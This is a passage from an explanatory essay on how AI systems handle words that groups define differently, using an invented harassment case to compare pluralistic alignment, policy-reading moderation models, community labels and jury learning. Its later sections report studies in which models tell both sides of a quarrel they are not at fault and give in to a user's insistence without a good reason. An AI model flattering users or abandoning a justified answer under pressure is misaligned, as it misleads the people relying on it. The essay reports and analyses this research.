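| Imitation | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Final reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |

Imitating only two teachers probably explains much of Think's loss of variety. The 4% figure does not show that preference training is harmless, because little variety was left for it to remove. The comparison is also imperfect because Instruct's imitation stage started from the version of Think that had already lost variety. These results come from one family of fairly small models.

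Think lost even more variety, 78%, on prompts about contested values. But its answers still tended to contradict one another, which a similarity score can miss, so Think may have lost more variety in how it answers than in what it concludes. Less variety can also come with better answers. In creative writing, both versions' stories beat the original model's more than 97% of the time.

### Rewards for confident answers

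Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect, based on other people's research, that training penalizes hedging and pushes models towards one confident interpretation. Zhang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence, although it concerns how developers evaluate models. Developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. In one of two collections of answer pairs, such a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that had divided human raters and 73.1% of those where raters agreed. In the other collection, it picked a winner less often when raters were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

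The judge marked down models that asked what the user meant. Among the most divisive prompts in a popular test, the researchers found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification, and its reply lost in five. Six cases are very few, but in a larger comparison, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. The judge seems to have penalized missing answers more than multiple interpretations, so answer C might have scored rather well.

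Judges' preferences can also enter the training data. Some of the comparisons used to train Olmo 3 Instruct came from a GPT model instead of people. A model trained this way could plausibly learn to stop asking which kind of recovery the user has in mind, but none of these experiments tested whether training on a biased judge's comparisons has that effect.

### Do models choose words in English?

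A model trained mostly on English might also favor English distinctions when it writes in other languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined four open models for signs of this. A model computes each word in a series of layers, and they converted the intermediate result at each layer into the nearest word. When one model wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "le" did not appear in English first.

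The English equivalent appeared in this way for 41% to 71% of the words the models wrote in Mandarin. The share was lowest for Aya, a model trained on 23 languages. The researchers also changed the models' internal states to push sentences towards a topic. This generally worked better when they derived the change from English sentences than from sentences in the language the model was writing in. That result is stronger evidence than the word-by-word readings because it shows that the English-like states affect the output.

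Other experiments suggest that models have concepts that aren't tied to any particular language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which researchers could change the language and content of a model's output independently, but *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the evidence for such concepts mixed. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English plus one other language and found that the second language also changed how English concepts related to each other.

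These experiments show that the training languages shape a model's concepts, but they don't test contested words. The German word "Sicherheit" covers both "safety" and "security". A model that internally settled on "safety" before writing "Sicherheit" might leave out the sense of "security" that a German reader also understands. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary words like "water" and "lake", which are much easier to translate than "safety".

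### Systems with room for one answer

A model sometimes settles on one meaning because the software around it accepts only "yes" or "no". Gur-Arieh and colleagues list content moderation and hiring tools among the systems that require a single label. The problem is older than language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe an automated assistant from the US tax authority that asks yes/no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on its answer and learn only later that courts disagree about what the word means.

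Image models have to make similar choices. A model asked for a picture of "a woman in a kitchen" can't draw the woman without giving her an age, or the kitchen without giving it a style. But a written answer can leave such details open or describe several possibilities.

A yes/no box clearly rules out a third answer, but it is less clear how much would change without the box. A hospital could test this by giving the same model the same files twice, once with the box and once with space for a sentence, and counting how many meanings of "recovered" appeared in the answers. If training had already pushed the model to give answer A 98% of the time, it would probably just write a longer version of answer A in the extra space.

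## How can one system serve groups that use a word differently?

Training pushes a model towards one meaning, but the people who run the system can still change what users see. Their methods for doing this differ considerably, as an invented example shows. An online platform hosts a local politics group and a support group for people who have been stalked. Dana, a town councillor, belongs to both. Somebody writes to her: "Third time asking, Dana. Why did you vote to close the library? You can't hide forever."

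The politics group defines harassment as threats, slurs, or messages that continue after the recipient has asked for them to stop. The support group also counts repeated demands for a reply when the recipient has stayed silent. Dana has neither replied nor asked the sender to stop, so the post is harassment by the support group's definition but probably not by the politics group's, though "You can't hide forever" comes close to a threat. The platform's AI system has to answer when somebody asks whether the post is harassment.

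### Show the meanings, or ask which one

The system can state both definitions and the verdict under each, or ask which definition the person has in mind. Either way, it has to notice that the definitions differ. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, asked two models for advice on subjects such as health, money and work, and put a contestable claim in each request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged in 24.7% of its first replies that its view was only one of several, and GPT-4o did so in 18.5%. These figures are not as low as they seem, because a third of the claims were broadly correct and another third broadly incorrect, so a model that made this acknowledgement only for the contested third would score 33%. The figures also come from models that are now old.

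Asking takes every user some time, including those whose meaning the system would have guessed correctly. Suppose a question takes 10 seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes 5 minutes to sort out. Asking saves time if the chance of a wrong guess is above 10/300, or about 3.3%. If a wrong guess takes only 30 seconds to sort out, the chance has to be above 33%. Asking about Dana's post is easily justified under the first assumption. But a long request may contain ten words like "harassment", and few people would want to answer ten questions before getting any help.

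Showing both meanings avoids the delay of asking users which one they mean, but it gives everyone more to read. It probably also scores better when developers grade models, since the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred it to asking.

A clarifying question also reveals only what one person means, which is enough for a private answer. But if the verdict goes into a moderation log that both groups use, a bare "yes" doesn't record which definition was used. The next moderator can't tell what it means, just as the reader of a hospital file marked "recovered" can't tell what that word meant to whoever wrote it.

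### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect several legitimate values or views instead of one average. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it:

- *Overton pluralism* presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
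- *Steerable pluralism* lets a user or operator choose a view, which the model then follows faithfully.
- *Distributional pluralism* matches how often people in some population give each answer. If 30% of the platform's users consider Dana's post harassment, the model answers yes 30% of the time.

The distributional form makes sense for simulating a survey but is a poor way to moderate, because somebody who asks once gets one answer picked at random.

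Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models cover the range of views. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions about politics and personal values. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them. Software grouped participants who voted alike. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4, and the model's score was the share of viewpoints covered. One question about gun control had six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33, even if two-thirds of participants held one of those two.

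The models' coverage averaged 0.39. Pooling all eight models' answers would have raised it to 0.69, so almost a third of the viewpoints were missing from every model's answers. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, the average was 0.48. A model could have scored 0.52 by satisfying only the largest group on each question, and just one of the eight scored higher.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings within large groups are noisier. Another possibility is that people don't feel represented by an answer that gives their view one sentence out of six. The score would then partly measure how much people like balanced answers. A system that correctly set out both definitions of harassment might still get poor ratings from both groups.

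A system can also raise its coverage by listing more views, so Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, pair coverage with validity, the share of a model's listed views that people actually hold. If the system lists five definitions of harassment and the platform's groups use only two, its coverage is perfect but its validity is 40%. Developers can train models to give such answers as well as prompt for them. Earlier work combined a general model with several community-specific ones and used another model to summarize the results, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives itself.

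A model can match the overall population while badly misjudging the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, which fits Dana's case well. Suppose 80% of the support group and 20% of the politics group would call her post harassment, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The true and predicted overall figures are both 50%, so the overall score doesn't show that the model is wrong by 60 points about each group. A small overall error can also hide a missing answer. If a group's members split 70/20/10 between three answers and the model predicts 70/30/0, it misplaces only a tenth of the total but omits an answer that one member in ten gave.

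Steering carries a similar risk. Telling a model to answer as a member of the support group will change its answers, but may turn them into a caricature. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far both the steered and the unsteered answers are from what real members say. Steering has worked only if it brings the answers closer. Even correct verdicts may not show that a model is following a group's policy. In one of the fields that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined, models reached similar accuracy despite differing greatly in how faithfully they followed an organisation's policy. A model could flag Dana's post because it takes "You can't hide forever" as a threat, and then miss a politely worded fourth request.

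### Give the model the group's own definition

The operator can supply the group's written definition with each post instead of relying on the model's existing assumptions about the group. In 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer provides a policy and a text, and the model returns a label with its reasoning, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. The support group could then change its definition of "harassment" by editing a document, without retraining the model.

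OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Accuracy on individual policies would be higher. For example, if there were five policies and errors were unrelated, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. At that rate, a platform with two definitions would label about 73% of posts correctly under both.

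Having a model read a policy for every post is also slow and expensive. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only those to its own policy-reading model. TechInformed reports that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better than this kind of model on some complex risks.

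A model can be highly accurate without following the definition it is given, because most definitions of harassment classify most posts the same way. Better tests keep the item the same and change the policy so that the correct verdict changes. A model that ignored the policy would still get one of the two verdicts right, so *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also measures whether models respond correctly to the policy change.

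*LPG* (2026) took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made the items acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, did so only 36% of the time, probably because it had learned what usually breaks rules and kept enforcing rules that had been deleted.

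The researchers behind *SingGuard* (2026) tested changes in both directions. Their results for a general model and for the slower, more careful version of their own were:

| Usual verdict | Verdict under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B correct | SingGuard correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Prohibited | Prohibited | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Prohibited | Allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
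| Allowed | Prohibited | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Both models did worst when the policy prohibited something that people usually allow. Part of this is probably general leniency, since Qwen3-VL-8B also missed nearly half of the items that were prohibited either way. Still, the support group's definition prohibits more than the usual one, so a model like this would enforce it less reliably than the politics group's definition, even if both groups' policies were equally clear.

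### Borderline posts

A written definition also has to be exact enough to apply. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small model for labelling content, explains that frontline reviewers at large platforms mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, so the platforms write black-and-white rules with increasing detail for awkward cases and instructions on when to pass a post to someone else. The support group may start with "anything that makes a member feel hunted", but software will need something like "three or more unanswered demands". That rule would include a fourth message sent after a year's silence but exclude two frightening ones sent within an hour.

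Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation. In a test described in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), several models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and usually chose the same label. When two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed, Qwen often labelled a post as safe when Gemma had labelled it "rude", and the two cited different parts of the policy. So even when a group writes its own definition, how it is applied still depends on which model the platform uses.

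A group that can't put its definition into words could supply decided cases instead. In *Case as Judge* (2026), twenty senior moderators labelled an initial library of cases over five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels received a second, blind review. When a new post arrives, the software retrieves similar cases, and each counts as a vote if the post meets that case's own similarity threshold. Newly logged cases are added to the library in batches, once moderators have checked a sample and agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

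For "harassment", the weak point is likely to be the similarity scores. The politics group's verdict depends on whether Dana has asked the sender to stop, and two threads could be almost identical except for that request. Wright and colleagues found that similarity scores can miss a "not", so the software could easily retrieve a case with the opposite verdict.

### Rerun the case in other words

A platform shouldn't trust a verdict that changes when somebody rewords the policy without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measures how often this happens. The models in the study judged records of AI agents' actions rather than posts, but the task was similar, since each model received a written policy and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy in several ways, such as replacing "must not" with "is prohibited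 from" or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning.

The study also measured how often a verdict changed when the same model received exactly the same text again. This turned out to be important:

| Model | Verdict changed on an identical rerun | Additional changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
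| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |

Moving the exceptions disrupted verdicts the most overall, changing 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the ordinary variation. The models did follow real changes in the policy. Switching from a strict version to a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

A platform could use this test routinely by running each post under several paraphrases of the group's definition and sending it to a person whenever the verdicts differ. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paraphrases would catch unstable verdicts that plain reruns would miss. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would add nothing to plain reruns, so the platform could skip them. About 5.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed after rewording. At that rate, a single paraphrase would send 55,000 of every million posts to moderators.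 The real number might well be lower, because Weng and colleagues deliberately used many ambiguous cases.

Moderators would also see many posts that aren't borderline. In 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changed verdicts, the policy's meaning had not changed and human annotators considered the case clear. For the smaller models, the share was 18 to 43%. An unstable verdict is therefore a rather weak sign that a word is ambiguous, and a system that used it to decide when to ask a clarifying question would ask many unnecessary ones.

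The check can't catch a mistake that a model makes consistently. If the support group's policy doesn't specify whether three demands within a minute count as repeated, every faithful paraphrase has the same gap, and the model may fill it the same way each time. The check also doesn't reveal that two groups disagree, because the verdict on Dana's post could be stable under each group's definition.

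### Let communities run their own labels

Bluesky lets communities apply their own definitions. Anyone can run a labelling service that attaches labels to posts or accounts, and users choose which to subscribe to. For each label, a user can have the app hide the post, show a warning first, or do nothing. Bluesky's own moderation service stays on for everyone who uses its app. The support group could run a service that labels Dana's post "harassment", while members of the politics group who don't subscribe would see the post as usual.

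Labels from different services add up, and one service can't cancel another's. If a user chooses to hide posts that service A labels as harassment, a post with that label is hidden even if service B examined it and found nothing wrong. Several services together are therefore stricter than any one of them. If their errors are unrelated, two services that each catch 60% of real harassment would catch 84% between them, but ten services that each wrongly label 2% of harmless posts would hide about 18% of those posts (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

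Someone who subscribes to two services may also see the label "harassment" used with two definitions, the politics group's and the support group's. Subscribers may not notice the difference unless the app shows who applied each label and what the labeler means by it.

A label only changes what its subscribers see. Dana can hide the post from herself, but the sender's followers can still read it and join in. This hardly matters for spoilers or pictures of spiders, since the only harm comes from seeing them. The harm from harassment often comes from what other people do, so a personal filter is a weaker remedy for it.

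### Predict who would disagree

Jury learning keeps the individual judgments that a majority vote would discard. The software learns how each person who rated the training posts tends to judge, then predicts how the members of a jury would vote on a new post. The operator chooses the jury's make-up.

That choice can decide the verdict. In the earlier example, 80% of the support group and 20% of the politics group would call Dana's post harassment. A jury of eight support group members and four politics group members would average 7.2 votes for harassment (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2). If the operator reverses the numbers, the average is 4.8 out of 12 and the post stays up. With six from each group, the average is six, so the vote either ties or is decided by chance.

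Giving every group equal seats isn't neutral, because the result depends on what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that, with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If the operator divided the support group into people stalked by former partners and people stalked by strangers, and gave each of the three groups four seats, the support group's share would rise from half to two-thirds. Weighting also can't represent a group that supplied no ratings.

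Smaller groups also have fewer ratings each, which makes the predictions less reliable. The predicted jurors can't respond to arguments either. If the sender had already apologised to Dana, a real jury could take that into account, but the software's predictions would reflect it only if something similar had affected earlier ratings.

Jury learning has an advantage over a single label because the platform can publish the vote along with the verdict. For example, it could report that seven of twelve predicted jurors considered the post harassment, and that six of those seven came from the support group. Both groups could then see where the disagreement lies. Publishing only the verdict would hide the jury's disagreement, as a majority vote does.

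### When both groups hear that they are right

Suppose the two groups' definitions differ on 20 of every 100 posts, and the system applies each group's definition perfectly. Each group would find that the system was right about all 100 posts, so accuracy scores and satisfaction surveys within either group would not show that the system had given contradictory verdicts on 20 of them.

The sender of the post asks in the politics group whether it is harassment and is told no, while Dana asks in the support group and is told yes. Each answer is correct by that group's definition, and each person reasonably assumes that the platform agrees with them. Dana then concludes that the moderators don't enforce their rules if they leave the post up, and the sender concludes that they are biased if they remove it. Neither finds out that the groups define harassment differently, so neither has a reason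 to ask for either definition to change.

Models sometimes tailor their verdicts like this without being told to. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, other users had judged the writer not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked the models about both versions. On average, the models told both people that they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts.

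Some of that may not be flattery. The models had to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault", so a model that blamed nobody would have answered "not at fault" both times. The rewritten stories may also have made the other person look better than they deserved. Even so, two people who compared answers would be surprised that the model had told them both "not at fault".

More recent models still side with both people in a conflict, but how often they do so depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with four newer models, using their public apps and the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. DeepSeek sided with both people in 43.0% of conflicts in its app and in 82.3% through the interface. ChatGPT's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A platform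 that wants to know how often its users get contradictory verdicts therefore has to test the product they use.

Answers that should present several views can become tailored to the user too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions when the user had revealed a belief. So someone who writes "I'm being harassed, aren't I?" may see less of the other definition than someone who asks neutrally.

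This also shows a weakness in distributional pluralism. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that if a system repeats each user's views back to them, its answers taken together reproduce the full range of users' views. Such a system could match the population exactly without ever showing anyone an opinion they didn't already hold.

### Explain a change of meaning

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose handling differences in how groups use a word within the conversation. When a user's view is contested, they want the model to acknowledge that its answer reflects one perspective, name the view that conflicts with the user's, and change its answer only for a reason it can give. They call the last of these "repair".

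Suppose the assistant has told Dana that the post isn't harassment under the politics group's rule, and she replies that it obviously is. A model that repaired the conversation, rather than just apologising and agreeing with her, would explain that the post is harassment under the support group's rule, because the sender has demanded a reply three times, but that the politics group's rule requires her to ask him to stop first. Dana would then know that there are two rules, why the answer she gets has changed, and what she could do so that his next message counts as harassment under both.

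To test this, the researchers wrote 198 two-step conversations. After the model's first reply, the user insisted or expressed annoyance but offered no new evidence or argument. Three annotators from outside the team scored the second reply by multiplying three numbers, so a zero on any one made the total zero. The first two numbers were each 1 or 0, depending on whether the reply acknowledged the limits of its perspective and whether it named the conflicting view. The third was 1 if the model held its position with a justification or changed it for a good reason, 0.5 if the reasons were mixed, and 0 if it gave in without a good reason.

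| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o (100 of the conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The models gave in least on questions with checkable facts and most on personal and professional matters, where words like "harassment" usually cause trouble. But the figures probably exaggerate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user may have been right. Annotators also had to count a change as giving in when the reasons for it were unclear, which makes the paper's share of well-reasoned changes more like a lower limit than the upper limit it describes.

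The test shows how two older models behaved under pressure, but not whether repair helps people, because nobody compared users who received an explained change with users who received plain agreement. An explained change might help Dana understand the two rules better, or she might find the assistant pedantic while she is frightened. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. One annotator might accept Dana's experience of being stalked as a reason to change the verdict, and another might accept only something in the written rule.

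### The same post under each method

If every method works as intended, the two groups see the following:

| Method | Politics group | Support group | Do they learn that they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both meanings | Both verdicts, with definitions | The same | Yes |
| Ask which meaning | Not harassment | Harassment | They learn that another meaning exists |
| Present the range of views | Several views of the post | The same | Yes, but not necessarily who holds which view |
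| Steer to the group's view | Not harassment | Harassment | No |
| Match the population | Yes or no, by chance | Yes or no, by chance | No, the system just seems erratic |
| Supply each group's definition | Not harassment | Harassment | Only if the platform publishes both definitions |
| Community labels | No label | Labelled or hidden | Only if they compare screens |
| Jury learning | One verdict, set by the jury's make-up | The same verdict | Only if the platform publishes the vote |
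| Repair in conversation | An explanation, if a member objects | The same | Only those who object |

The platform can combine these methods. It could supply each group's definition, paraphrase it to find verdicts that change with the wording, and add a line to an answer when the other group's definition gives a different result. That line would be easy to add, because the system would already have both definitions and would only need to run the post once with each. Most users would rarely have to read it, since the two definitions would agree on most posts.

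The platform still has to decide what to do with the post. It can show the post in one group and hide it in the other, but Dana belongs to both, so it must also decide whether she sees it.

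## Who should decide what a shared word means?

Whether the platform shows Dana the post or hides it, it has to favor one group's definition of harassment over the other's. That choice could belong to the platform's owner, the model's developer, the groups themselves, a government, or the people who send and receive such messages. Each option has defenders, who often mix up three questions: what the word means, who may change its meaning, and whether users can see that somebody chose that meaning.

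### Rewording principles until everyone agrees

He et al. want developers to reword a system's principles until different readers apply them the same way. They compare AI training with American law. Legislators often write vague laws, sometimes because vague text is easier to agree on and sometimes because they can't foresee every case. Agencies then add detailed regulations, and courts follow earlier decisions and can strike down a criminal law too vague to guide anyone. A company that trains a model to choose whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run" has no such institutions, so the model's reading becomes the rule.

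The researchers also built software to do the rewording. One model applied each principle to real chatbot conversations twelve times, each time with a different instruction on how to read the principle, such as narrowly or broadly. Another model proposed new wordings, and the software looked for the one that caused the least disagreement. It measured disagreement as −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the twelve readings that gave verdict *i*. This is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. The researchers tried this on the five principles that caused the most disagreement, then tested the results on 5,000 other conversations.

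| Subject of the principle | Original: a response must... | Revised: a response must... | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | discourage and oppose it | not promote or condone it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | respect them | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | respect it | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
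| Threats to humanity | minimize them | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | minimize them | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revisions about torture, privacy and freedom of thought all replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. (The paper contradicts itself about which wording of the torture principle came first.) A spreadsheet formula, like the one that could divide models over "humanity's benefit", neither opposes nor condones torture, so every reader would agree that it meets the revised principle. Much of the improvement may therefore come from conversations like this, to which the principle is irrelevant.

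The principle about threats to humanity is a good test case for safety rules. Its original score of 0.413 is about what you would get if one of the twelve readings differed from the rest in every conversation. The revised score is what you would get if one reading differed in 8% of conversations and all twelve matched in the others. That consistency is useful, since few people want a model to act on its own theory of what threatens humanity. But the revised phrase "global risks and harm" is no more exact than "threats". It still doesn't settle whether a model should help a virologist make a virus more contagious to prepare a vaccine, and a random sample of chatbot conversations will contain few such cases. A principle would also get a perfect score if the model gave every conversation the same verdict. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author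 intended.

They did not revise the principle about universal equality and fair treatment, on which their five models disagreed so often. Suppose a town asks an assistant to draft fair rules for awarding a scholarship. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka distinguish justice based on achievement from justice based on need, so one model might favor students with the best grades and another those from the poorest families. A developer could end the disagreement by changing the principle to "judge every applicant by the same exam", but this would choose achievement over need. Models can also favor one idea of fairness without any rewording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some plausible ideas of fairness require taking those differences into account.

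Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore object to treating disagreement between models as noise, because it can reflect reasonable moral differences that agreement would hide. Their objection is convincing for the scholarship but much less so for the spreadsheet formula. The two sides also agree more than they seem to, since He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can reflect legitimate trade-offs, and both groups complain about the lack of reviews and appeals, which better wording doesn't provide.

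### Whose ordinary meaning?

Developers can instead leave a word undefined and rely on what people normally mean by it. Anthropic comes close to this with its Claude models. It trains them to be "broadly good" and to reason about what that means in different circumstances, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that ethical disagreement is real but that "there is a kind of shared ethic".

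The best argument for this approach is that people use "good" competently without being able to define it, and any definition would probably fail in unforeseen cases. It has some experimental support. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a test by the team behind Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. The team gave one model a single general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. That model behaved quite well and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human ratings.

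The article also gives the main objection, crediting it to the researchers who ran this kind of test. A model takes its meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favor the perspectives best represented there, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. Wright and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia suggests that a model would often favor English speakers' perspectives, at least when it writes in English.

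Ordinary usage also varies from place to place. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) list four ideas of fairness that different cultures hold: equal shares, shares according to need, rewards according to effort, and respect for an established hierarchy. They also argue that people can't tell which of their own moral beliefs other cultures share, because people learn all their moral beliefs in the same way. If so, a developer would find it hard to identify a shared ethic even if one exists.

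A shared ethic probably exists for many cases, since people nearly everywhere would condemn poisoning a neighbor's well. But it helps least when people disagree about how to use a word, as they did over the trampoline, and those are the cases where someone needs an answer. Anthropic seems aware of this difficulty, since the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows that there may be neither a universal ethics nor a privileged consensus.

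Relying on a word's ordinary meaning also leaves open who settles disputes about that meaning. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. Businesses that build on Claude come next, followed by users. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with trying to think through problems that its competitors have largely ignored, but argues that the constitution has structural defects. Publishing the constitution lets outsiders see what the company wants from its models, but a user who asks whether something is "good" won't necessarily learn that the answer depended on a choice between meanings.

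### Who speaks for a community?

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, don't think AI systems should depend on a shared ethic. They doubt that people would reach the same values even with unlimited time and information, because many disagreements survive education and debate. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together despite these disagreements. They want each community to shape the norms of the AI systems it uses, with users, app developers, platforms and regulators sharing authority over those norms.

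Their most practical argument is that local norms would make models less bland and more useful. If developers don't know whether a model is talking to someone in a quiet library or a group in a busy casino, they have to choose behavior that suits the library. A comedy writer and a company's technical support desk then get much the same assistant, even though a mildly offensive joke might be welcome to the writer and unacceptable from the support desk.

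Some members of a community have more power than others to decide what its words mean. Suppose a religious community runs a counselling assistant, and its elders define "abuse" as violence that causes injury. A woman whose husband takes her wages and reads her messages asks whether this is abuse. The assistant follows the community's norms and answers no, although she had no part in setting those norms.

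Two of Leibo and colleagues' examples raise the same problem. They mention caste systems as an expression of one idea of fairness, but people at the bottom of a caste system may have a different idea. They also cite the federal enforcement of school desegregation after the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* as a case of people obeying a law they disliked because the state forced them to. Segregation was the local norm in those districts, but the Black families there had not chosen it.

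Leibo and colleagues do say that local norms must respect "broader societal constraints", which might protect the woman. They don't explain how to decide what those constraints are or when an outsider should overrule a community. Mushkani goes a little further and would exclude definitions that deny some people equal standing or remove rights protected by law, but only if whoever excludes them gives public reasons and allows an appeal.

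Leibo and colleagues' main goal is to prevent conflicts that tear societies apart, but a community can avoid such conflicts and still treat its weaker members badly. They point out that a society can function when many people only act as if they agree with its rules, so a community in which the woman keeps quiet may be stable.

Sharing authority among several bodies could still help her if she can reach one outside the community. For example, the assistant could add that other organisations define abuse more broadly and tell her how to contact one. The elders might see even that as interference. Taking the decision away from communities doesn't always protect minorities, because a national majority can also impose a definition on a small group that had no say in it.

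### When a government asks for neutrality

Elected governments can claim an authority that companies lack, because voters can remove them. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, contains the instructions to agencies. Developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

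The memo covers only the government's own models, so a private hospital or social network can still use any model it likes. Any large buyer may reasonably specify what it wants. There is also some evidence that models are politically biased. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47%, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures depend on what the newspaper counted as left-leaning.

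One objection is that whoever is in office decides what counts as neutral. The memo doesn't define "ideological" or set a score that a model has to reach. The order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases it is meant to keep out, according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has said the order is mainly aimed at these policies. A later administration could keep the word "neutral" and apply it to different views. If an agency asked a model to design a scholarship today, officials might well count a proposal to favor under-represented groups as ideological, but they may not notice that a proposal to go by grades alone also takes a side.

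The memo requires less than the order's title implies. Vendors have to provide an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, help for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask how the vendor has instructed the model to respond when information is "subject to individual interpretation", and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The exception for judgments that users can readily see may matter a great deal. On a natural reading, it would allow a model to recommend awarding the scholarship by need if it told the user that this was a choice and that others would go by grades.

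The requirement is still in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the government extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where feasible.

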